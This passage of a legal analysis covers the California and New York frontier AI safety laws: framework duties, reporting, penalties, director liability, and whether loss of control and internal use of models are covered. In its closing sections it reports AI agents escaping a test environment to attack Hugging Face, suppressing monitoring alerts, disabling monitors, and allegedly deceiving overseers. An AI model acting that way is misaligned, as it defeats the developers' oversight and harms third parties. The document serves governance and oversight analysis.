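The central command is the same in both states. Large developers must have a frontier AI framework, which the acts define as documented technical and organizational protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. They must write it, put it into practice, "comply with" it and post it prominently on their websites. The framework must cover ten subjects:

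1. how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
2. the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. the safeguards it applies in light of those assessments;
4. how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. its use of third parties to assess the risks and test whether the safeguards work;
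6. when it updates the framework, and when it has changed a model enough to owe new disclosures;
7. how it protects unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior, from tampering and theft;
8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. the internal governance that ensures people carry out these processes;
10. how it manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

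The acts specify the subjects a developer must address and leave most of the answers to the developer. Neither lists dangerous capabilities with a score above which a company must not release a model. Gluck notes that neither explicitly requires any particular test, which leaves open how much testing a developer must do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains California's reasoning for this design. The companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims.

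Because developers must "comply with" their own frameworks, the promises they write there become legal obligations. Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release, and the company skips the test for one model to meet a launch date. It has broken the law even if the model proves harmless. If the framework had promised only to "consider external testing where appropriate", the same decision would probably have been lawful. Precise promises are much easier for a plaintiff or attorney general to enforce, so a company's lawyers have a reason to prefer loose wording.

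New York's wording discourages vagueness slightly more than California's. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" the ten subjects, while the RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Gluck thinks the change of verb may have no practical effect, although "handles" could imply somewhat more attention to what the company actually does. Morrison Foerster calls the required frameworks identical. Both readings give too little weight to "in detail", which a court would have trouble ignoring. A general statement of principles might satisfy California's law but not New York's.

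Most companies will presumably write one framework for both states, so New York's standard could determine how specific that framework is. The added detail would also matter in California, because a company that makes more specific promises can break them in more ways.

Internal governance, the ninth subject, is the part of each framework provision that comes closest to addressing the board's role, but neither provision mentions directors. A developer could assign the work to a committee of executives without violating either one. New York's cybersecurity regulation, by contrast, gives the board its own duties. SB 53 mentions directors only in its provisions on employees' disclosures, and the RAISE Act does not mention them at all. The duty to see that information about the framework reaches the board therefore has to come from Delaware law.

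Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and update them as appropriate. They may change a framework without a regulator's approval, even to weaken it, but they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company that sees it is about to break a commitment in its framework can therefore withdraw the commitment first and publish its justification afterward.

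The acts do not specify which version of a framework binds a developer between the day it changes the framework and the day it publishes the change. A company that skipped a test and then revised its framework to excuse itself, without publishing the revision, could argue that it had followed its current framework. An attorney general would answer that the law requires the company to follow a published one. The attorney general's argument seems better, since a developer could otherwise rewrite its obligations in private, but no court has considered the point.

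### Transparency reports and false statements

Unlike a framework, which covers a developer's general practice, a transparency report covers one model. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Each report must include the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company.

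Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document many companies already publish with a new model. Giving a model to an outside organization mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer can send a model to testers without publishing a report first.

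The summaries make the framework easier to enforce. If a framework promises an assessment before every deployment and the report for a new model does not mention one, anyone can see the mismatch by comparing the two public documents. Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the assessment was any good. Developers may redact both documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and they must keep the unredacted information for five years. The original should therefore still exist if a shareholder or regulator becomes suspicious two years after a release.

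Large developers also send the state periodic summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, which the state keeps confidential.

Both acts prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they have implemented and followed their frameworks. Neither ban is limited to the documents the acts require, so the text would, on its face, cover a chief executive who falsely told an interviewer that the company had completed every safety test its framework required.

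An exception covers statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Because a statement must meet both conditions, the exception is narrower than the protection directors have in Delaware. A company that sincerely but carelessly tells the public that its safeguards work may violate the statute, even though a director who shared that sincere but careless belief would still have a good defense to an oversight claim.

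### Penalties and who can enforce them

A large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a compliant document that the act requires, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and New York caps it at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amount depends on how severe the violation was. New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster.

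Neither act explains how to count violations. A developer that promises five tests and skips all of them before a release might have violated its framework once or five times, so its maximum California penalty could be $1 million or $5 million.

Missing the annual review is not itself on the list of penalty triggers, because a review is neither a document nor an incident report. In practice, it would often still lead to a penalty. The framework has to describe how the developer revisits and updates it, so a developer that commits to a yearly review and then skips it has failed to follow its own framework.

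A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law, but the attorney general cannot fine it under either act. Its directors could still have allowed a violation of positive law. Shareholders seeking damages from them would have to point to some loss other than a fine, such as a canceled contract.

Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. Gluck lists injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, among the remedies available in New York, but New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), the codified penalty section, provides only for monetary penalties. The same section allows a developer to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. That argument might help a developer after a catastrophe, but not one that failed to follow its framework, since that violation doesn't require harm.

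New York's act also states that it creates no private right of action, so a person injured by a model cannot sue under it. Shareholders in a derivative suit do not need such a right, because they sue under corporate law. Both acts leave rights and remedies under existing law intact. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) shows that New York's provision preserving those rights and remedies was unchanged in November 2026.

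### New York's office and filing duty

The RAISE Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that wrote New York's cybersecurity regulation. Large developers fund the office in proportionate shares. It receives incident reports and can write rules to implement the act. New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) also allows it to consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks or more information after an incident.

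Any such rules would themselves be positive law, and they could be more specific than the statute. The department has been willing to impose duties on boards, as in its cybersecurity regulation, but it is less clear whether the RAISE Act would let it do so. The power to implement the act "as needed" might support a rule on internal governance, which is one of the ten framework subjects, but the act's examples all concern information that developers give to the state or the public. California's Office of Emergency Services has a much smaller role. It receives reports, and its rulemaking power under SB 53 is limited to recognizing federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's.

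New York also requires a disclosure statement that has no equivalent in SB 53. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file with the office. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to give the company's names and addresses, its major owners and three points of contact. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, but the cutoff is 50 percent for a publicly traded company. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or ownership of the model passes to someone else.

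The office can penalize violations of this duty after notice and a hearing, without waiting for the attorney general. The penalty for not filing, or for not correcting false information, is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. The penalty clause refers to a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. It presumably means a frontier model belonging to a large developer.

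The filing is among the closest things to a yes-or-no duty in either act, and a board could verify compliance in a minute, but the duty has very little to do with whether the company's models are dangerous.

The main differences between the two laws are as follows.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Geographic limit | None stated | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state |
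| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None in the act |
| Disclosure statement | None | Required, with renewal at least every two years |
| Rulemaking | Recognition of equivalent federal reporting rules | Broad power to implement the act |
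| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, with the office penalizing filing violations |

### Illinois and further proposals

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the act's main addition is a requirement that large developers hire independent auditors. Advocates had wanted audits in the California and New York laws too, but they were dropped from both, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1,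 2028, as the start date for both the framework duty and the audits.

The auditor will check each year whether the developer has complied with the act's framework requirements. Wilson Sonsini explains that the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The auditor can therefore see parts of the framework that the public cannot. The audit report must address whether the developer substantially complied. Because the audit is about compliance, a company that carefully follows a weak framework could receive a clean report.

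Two California bills from the same legislative session also concern outside checks on AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed having the state designate private organizations to certify AI models and giving certified developers a defense to some injury suits. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enroll with the state and follow conduct rules. Neither bill, as introduced, changed SB 53's framework duty or penalties. A bill's final terms can differ from its first version, as they did with New York's RAISE Act.

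SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year afterward, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department can only recommend changes, so the thresholds stay the same unless the legislature acts. In November 2026, the Carnegie report by Ziosi and other contributors still listed which companies to cover and how detailed frameworks need to be among the questions California faced in putting the law into practice.

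New York Senate bill S10456, which State Senate records list as in committee, would go further than any of these measures. It would require the new office to set minimum standards for frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". A developer that followed its own framework could then still violate the law if the framework was too weak. SB 53 and the RAISE Act currently leave it largely to developers to decide whether their safeguards are adequate.

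## Whether a disclosure law makes the catastrophic risk itself a compliance matter

SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave most decisions about safeguards to developers, so it is uncertain how far the two laws make the catastrophic risk itself a compliance matter. There are three plausible readings.

On the narrow reading, only publishing and reporting are compliance matters. On the middle reading, a large developer is also legally bound to keep the promises in its own framework. On the broad reading, the acts require developers to take adequate care against catastrophe, regardless of what they promised in their frameworks.

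Which reading is correct determines what directors may lawfully decide. If the law requires only the paperwork, a board can knowingly accept a dangerous model as a business risk, provided the company publishes its documents and files its reports. If the law also requires the precautions, the board cannot choose to go without them.

### The narrow reading

Legislators' descriptions of their aims give the narrow reading some support. SB 53's official title begins with "Transparency". In the enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, the legislature found that the major developers already had safety frameworks but that not all developers reported consistently enough to protect the public. New York's legislature placed the framework duty under the heading "Transparency requirements". Most of the duties in both acts are to tell the public or the state something.

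The framework duty doesn't fit a disclosure-only reading. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and both penalty clauses list failure to comply with the framework separately from failure to publish a compliant document. That reading would leave "implement" and "comply with" without effect, a result courts try to avoid. The attorney general could sue a developer that skipped tests its framework promised, even if the developer fully disclosed the omission.

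### The broad reading

The broad reading relies on the legislative findings that precede the operative rules. California's legislature wrote that it aimed to increase transparency, but that safety would also depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. In an earlier finding, it wrote that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks unless people develop them with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. A shareholder could argue from these passages that a developer violates the law by releasing a model carelessly, even if its framework allowed the release.

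This argument is weak. Findings can help a court interpret an unclear provision, but neither act has an operative provision that requires due care, and neither penalty clause mentions it. California's sentence contrasts the transparency the legislature meant to create with the due care that safety will also need. It reads like an acknowledgment that the act leaves part of the problem unsolved. The New York State Assembly text has "and" in place of "but", which softens the contrast without adding a duty.

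The history of both laws also counts against the broad reading. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says the original RAISE Act required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York's legislature then repealed that version, and a court would hesitate to use a finding to restore requirements that legislators had removed from the operative text.

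California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Sarah Abrams, head of claims at the insurer Baleen Specialty, notes in a guest post on The D&O Diary that SB 1047 would have required "kill switches" for AI systems, which SB 53 does not require.

Even if a court accepted the broad reading, shareholders would gain less than they might hope, because "due care" is a vague standard and red-flag claims require violations too obvious for directors to have missed in good faith. Directors could often point to an expert who had told them the company's precautions were proportionate.

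### The middle reading

The middle reading takes "comply with" literally. The law requires a developer to apply any safeguard it writes into its framework, even though the legislature did not choose that safeguard. ARI considers SB 53 far too weak but agrees that it "holds AI developers legally accountable to their own commitments".

Those commitments concern the danger as well as the paperwork, and keeping them may mean running expensive tests or delaying a launch. Depending on what each company wrote, one developer could be legally required to test a model for weapons knowledge while its competitor could treat the same test as a business decision.

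The wording matters more for a claim that directors knowingly allowed a violation, because a shareholder would need to identify a particular promise that the company broke. A reporting-system claim requires less, as it did for Blue Bell's shareholders. A board that receives no reports on catastrophic risk cannot know whether its company is following a framework about that risk. For that board, the middle reading leads to nearly the same result as the broad one.

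A March 2026 post from Stanford Law School applies similar reasoning to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes the mechanisms by which it improves itself and each version gets better at making further changes. The post argues that self-improvement experiments are internal use of a model and so fall under SB 53's framework and reporting duties, which makes governing them effectively "part of a statutory compliance obligation" for the boards of covered companies. At a company below the statute's computing threshold, a shareholder would have to base the whole case on what the board knew about the danger and what it did in response.

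The post's conclusion depends on the middle reading. A duty to summarize risk assessments does not by itself require a company to control the risk well, and no provision of SB 53 requires governance to be "effective". But if a company promises in its framework that a human will approve any change a model makes to its own training code, SB 53 requires that approval. Directors who hear that researchers are bypassing it are then on notice of a violation of law.

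The post is more cautious about what a violation proves, and advises shareholders to treat a failure to report to the state as one part of a detailed factual record rather than as an independent ground for liability. This is sound advice, because a company's breach does not show what its directors knew or intended.

The post then argues that a board has a bad-faith problem if it heard its lawyers' advice about SB 53 and ignored it, but not if its lawyers never told it about the law. But the uninformed directors could face the same claim as Blue Bell's directors if they never heard about the law because they had made no effort to set up reporting on the company's central legal duties. Ignorance is a much better defense for directors who had a reasonable reporting system that failed to deliver the advice.

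### The objection that SB 53 sets no minimum

ARI's main objection is that SB 53 does not require a developer's commitments to be good enough. In its view, a company could publish a framework admitting that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risk, and could drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version. The company would not have to reduce even a substantial risk it had found in a model already in use. If ARI is right, the commitments that the middle reading makes legally binding could require almost nothing of companies.

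The "essentially nothing" example is probably overstated. Both acts define a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and a document that refuses to do any of these things does not meet that definition. An attorney general could argue the company had failed to publish a compliant document. In New York, the company would also have to explain "in detail" how it handles each required subject.

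This minimum is very low, though. A company could set its danger thresholds so high that no foreseeable model would reach them, or promise to apply whatever safeguards its executives consider suitable, and still have protocols on the required subjects. ARI is right that SB 53 gives a court no standard for calling those protocols inadequate, and New York's current text does not provide one either.

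The ban on false statements makes a weak framework riskier for a developer. A developer may choose poor safeguards, but it may not mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. It must either admit the weakness to customers and legislators or risk a violation by claiming its safeguards are stronger than they are. Abrams expects gaps between a company's published safety documents and what its board knew to lead to claims of misrepresentation and failed oversight. The ban does not stop a company from doing little if it is open about it.

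It should have more effect on a company that wants to abandon a promise. Developers must publish a justification for any material change to a framework. Neither act requires a good justification, but the justification is also a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, so it must not be materially misleading.

Suppose a company drops the outside testing it promised because a rival is about to launch, then publishes an explanation that its internal tests have become more reliable. If the board's minutes record the real reason, the company is now responsible for a false statement instead of a broken promise, and any directors who approved the explanation knew it was false. Saying that it dropped the testing because it took too long would probably be lawful, but few companies would want to publish that.

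An honest decision to weaken a framework would remain lawful, and courts would probably treat it as a business decision, like Boeing's production targets. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that developers grade their own work against standards they also write, and it considers those standards largely inadequate.

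### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The Midas Project also made an early public accusation that a developer had violated SB 53. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes it as the company's first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote that it was activating the associated safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold.

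OpenAI's framework requires protections against misalignment for models with high cybersecurity risk, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). These protections are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. The Midas Project alleged that the High classification triggered this requirement and that OpenAI did not appear to have met it before the release.

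OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" but rejected the Midas Project's interpretation. It said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. OpenAI had included this clarification in the model's safety report.

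OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project countered that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework was unambiguous.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) cited experts who doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, this time for large-scale internal use.

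In the February dispute, both sides treated the framework's wording as the test of legality. OpenAI reportedly argued that it had followed its framework, not that SB 53 allowed it to ignore the framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose their own plans and change them, as long as they follow them and are honest. His description of the law is close to the middle reading.

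Neither act has a rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. A court could interpret unclear wording against the company that drafted it, as courts often do with contracts, or accept any reasonable reading that the company held at the time. The first approach would do more to discourage deliberate vagueness.

OpenAI's use of a safety report to clarify its framework raises another problem. If the framework had always required the safeguards only when both conditions were met, OpenAI was just explaining the existing rule. But if the framework had required them for every model with high cyber risk, OpenAI was in effect announcing a weaker rule. A developer that makes such a change has to publish the modified framework and justify the change.

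Even if the Midas Project's interpretation is correct, the dispute would give shareholders a weak oversight case against OpenAI's directors. A director who relies in good faith on expert advice about an unclear commitment has not knowingly broken the law. Shareholders would have a better case if board records showed that the directors believed the safeguards were mandatory but approved the release without them.

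### A skipped test

An invented example with clearer promises shows where the three readings lead. A large developer is about to release a model that might help someone make a pathogen, and the facts differ in one of these ways:

- The framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release. They need another month, a rival is about to launch, and the board approves the release without the test.
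- The framework provides for the company's own staff to assess biological risk and never promises an outside test. The board approves the release without one.
- The framework promises the outside test, and the biologists carry it out and find the risk below the framework's threshold. After the release, a group uses the model to make a pathogen that kills sixty people, and the company reports the incident on time.

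The table shows whether the company has violated the statute.

| Facts | Narrow reading | Middle reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised test skipped | Only if the company concealed it | Yes | Yes |
| Test never promised | No | No | Possibly, if due care required the test |
| Framework followed, people killed | No | No | Possibly, if the precautions were too weak |

The directors who skipped the promised test face the greatest risk of liability. On the middle reading, the company has broken the law even if the model never harms anyone, and the minutes show that the directors knew. A shareholder could bring a knowing-violation claim against them, and an exculpation clause would not protect them. Their best defense would be a lawyer's advice, given before the vote, that the framework allowed an exception. Arguing that the early launch made commercial sense would not help. If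 the directors had learned of the omission only after the release and then done nothing, the shareholder would have a red-flag claim instead.

The shareholder would still find it difficult to recover a large sum. If the model harms nobody, the company's loss may be little more than legal costs and a penalty of up to $1 million. If someone uses the model to make a weapon, the loss could be enormous, but the shareholder would have to show that the missing test caused it. The biologists might have found nothing, and the judge in Clovis raised a similar doubt about causation.

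The same decision carries much less legal risk if the framework never promised an outside test. A framework must cover the use of third parties, but in California a company can probably meet that requirement by explaining that it relies on its own staff. On the narrow and middle readings, the directors have made a business decision, and their shareholders would face the same obstacle as those in SolarWinds.

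The directors could lose this protection if they let the company falsely tell the public that outsiders had tested the model, since that would misstate how it manages catastrophic risk. Their protection would also be weaker if their own staff had warned them that the model would probably help someone kill people. A judge might then treat this as the extreme case that Glasscock left open in SolarWinds, in which ignoring a business risk could amount to bad faith.

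If a company follows its framework and people still die, its directors are in a similar position to those in Stone v. Ritter, whose compliance system existed but failed. Neither act lists causing a catastrophe among the violations it penalizes. The victims' families could still sue the company under ordinary injury law, perhaps for more than it could pay. Even the broad reading would add little to a case against the directors, because a company's inadequate care does not prove that its board acted in bad faith.

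These results do not match how dangerous each board's decision was. The directors who skipped a promised test and those who never promised one released the same model with the same gap in their knowledge, but only the company that had made the stronger commitment clearly broke the law.

### Who can sue, and for which losses

New York's RAISE Act provides that nothing in it creates "a private right of action associated with violations of this article". A shareholder can still rely on a violation in a derivative suit, because the claim is that the directors were disloyal under corporate law. Directors might argue that such a suit is a private action of the kind the act excludes, but the violation only helps to prove the disloyalty, and the shareholder seeks no remedy under the act.

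The clause also governs only what New York's act creates. Another section preserves existing rights and remedies, and derivative suits long predate the act. Earlier oversight cases support this view. Shareholders of Clovis and AmerisourceBergen could base oversight claims on alleged breaches of drug regulation, even though private parties cannot sue to enforce the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

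California's safety provisions contain no comparable clause. Only the attorney general can recover SB 53's civil penalty, and a derivative suit would not seek that penalty.

Both acts also exclude "loss of value of equity" from property damage, so a framework does not have to address a model failure that would only erase the developer's market value. For the purposes of these acts, such a failure is a business risk for the board to oversee.

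The exclusion does not limit the damages directors may owe in a derivative suit, because it applies only for the purposes of the two acts and corporate law determines those damages. They compensate the company for its own losses, such as fines, legal costs and canceled contracts, rather than shareholders for the fall in their stock. The exclusion probably does show, as directors could argue, that legislators wanted to protect the public rather than investors. But Blue Bell's shareholders could rely on food-safety law even though its purpose is to protect consumers.

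### Suits under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has tried to use older laws against unsafe AI development. He sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he brought one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other for public nuisance. The state is seeking injunctions, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. SB 53's penalty clause allows much larger fines per violation but does not provide for injunctions or the surrender of profits.

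The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The alleged failure resembles a breach of the framework duty. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. If that is accurate, it supports another of ARI's objections, that California has no systematic way to verify whether developers keep their commitments.

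In its nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. If a court agreed, the danger itself could make a company's testing unlawful, whatever its framework promised. Shareholders would then have much of what the broad reading offers, without having to derive a duty of care from SB 53's legislative findings.

OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. No court had ruled on the state's claims as of mid-November.

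Private groups are also using the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The plaintiffs, who include the consumer group Public Citizen, want a court to order the companies to change their conduct. Private groups cannot collect SB 53's penalties, but that alone does not bar such a suit.

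While these cases are pending, directors can still believe in good faith that their companies' testing is lawful. An injunction would make that much harder. If a judge ordered OpenAI to isolate its experimental models in a particular way, directors who knowingly let the company disobey could hardly defend that as a business decision.

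## Whether loss of control and internal use of models are covered

A developer can lose control of a model before any customer has access to it, because staff test experimental versions inside the company and may use them to write code or do research. California's SB 53 requires large developers to plan for this danger in their frameworks and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. It also requires all frontier developers to report certain incidents, though this duty is much narrower than the planning duty. New York's act follows the same approach but does not take effect until 2027, so the incidents of 2026 have tested only California's.

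### Planning for internal use

Some of SB 53's duties begin only when a developer deploys a model, which AGORA's copy of the act defines as making it available to a third party. A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it keeps inside the company.

The framework duty fills much of this gap, because two of the ten subjects a framework must address deal with internal use, and one of them specifically includes models that get around oversight. Suppose a developer's framework promises that staff will always monitor its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). If the company leaves some agents unmonitored over a weekend, it has failed to comply with its framework, even if the agents do nothing wrong.

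SB 53 does not define "internal use", and testing is the hardest case to classify. Counting testing as internal use seems the better interpretation, especially since SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally. Running hundreds of agents on a model for days is use in the ordinary sense, and the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing a model as well as from using it. A developer could still argue that testing comes before use, because the act treats extensive internal use as something a company decides on after reviewing its assessments.

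A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model being trained from scratch may not qualify until its training passes that total. An experimental version of an existing frontier model qualifies from the start, because the total includes the computing used to train the earlier model.

The framework only has to address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer may reasonably conclude that a coding agent that sometimes deletes the wrong files poses no such risk.

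Every three months, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. They may set another reasonable schedule if they tell the office in writing, but SB 53 does not specify what interval is reasonable. The office must restrict access to the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The office's annual public report will cover critical safety incidents but not internal use.

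These summaries are a weak way for the state to learn about a loss of control. They contain a developer's conclusions about risk, so a summary could be accurate and still omit an agent's escape the month before. SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the full assessment. A developer that never did an assessment might have nothing to summarize, although it would probably have violated its framework by then.

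### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Incident reports are supposed to tell the state what has actually gone wrong. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (removal), that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
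- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until someone died or was injured as a result. The provision on weights does not specify who must take them, so it would also cover a model that copied its own weights to an outside server, under the same condition. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a broader version that also counts property damage, but that version helps determine which employees the chapter protects and does not add to what the company must report.

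A catastrophic risk most naturally "materializes" when the mass casualties or the billion-dollar loss occur. A regulator could argue that if defenders stopped an attack after $5 million in losses, but it could foreseeably have cost $1 billion, the risk still materialized and did some harm. That reading is possible, but it would extend the provision to near misses, which the legislature could have mentioned if it wanted them reported. SB 53 defines property to include intangible property, so damage to data or software can count toward the $1 billion.

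SB 53 does not define "loss of control" either, but it limits which incidents must be reported mainly by requiring death or bodily injury. A minor injury to one person is enough, but property damage does not count. An agent that escaped and caused a bank to lose $900 million would therefore not trigger a report for loss of control if nobody was hurt.

Deception is the only kind of incident that requires no harm, but the model must deceive its own developer, and must do so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Lying to a customer or breaking into another company's network is not enough. An agent that openly ignores an instruction doesn't qualify either, because it hasn't deceived its developer.

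The exception for tests covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception itself. If researchers are testing how well a model writes software and the model hides its actions from their monitoring system, the exception does not apply. Even then, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and SB 53 provides no baseline for measuring the increase. A developer could say that the episode only confirmed a risk it had already assessed.

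Developers make these judgments first because they have the evidence. The public can also report incidents, but will rarely know what happened inside a company's test environment. The legislature clearly considered such events, because the reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model.

### The Hugging Face incident

According to the California Attorney General's complaint, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The complaint also relays OpenAI's account that the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored the agents in ways its own researchers considered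 important.

California said the attack that OpenAI itself disclosed did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) says Politico had already reported that the incident fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and Constantin writes that none of these events triggered the law.

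The state's conclusion about reporting fits most of the definition. The agents' conduct resembled two of the kinds of conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control. But no account of the attack mentions a death, an injury or damage close to $1 billion. Without one of these, only the deception provision could have required a report.

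That provision is harder to rule out. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's models in general try to deceive monitors about their misbehavior. The provision would not apply if the agents that attacked Hugging Face simply escaped OpenAI's notice. If they tried to deceive monitors, the remaining question would be whether their deception demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk.

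A later disclosure may come closer to meeting the definition. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. Suppressing an alert so that staff believe nothing is wrong looks like a deceptive technique, though switching off a monitor in plain view may not be. The company would also have to consider what the agents could have done while unmonitored.

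Politico's broader point about enforcement is less certain, because a company can violate its framework without an incident to report. If OpenAI's framework required safeguards that the company omitted during the tests, as some experts suspected, the company violated SB 53 whether or not the agents hurt anyone. OpenAI's admission about monitoring would help the state's case, but the company did not necessarily promise in its framework everything that researchers considered important. The attorney general would still have to identify a promise in the framework and show that it applied to testing.

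A board could easily miss this distinction. Directors who asked management only for a list of critical safety incidents might have received an empty list for July. They would not have learned whether the company was following its framework on internal use.

### OpenAI's request to widen SB 53

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring of frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around internal security controls.

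The request would remove the uncertainty about whether testing is internal use. It also does not require an injury, and the word "could" suggests that a developer would have to watch for dangerous conduct before an attack succeeded. The attack on Hugging Face appears to be what OpenAI had in mind.

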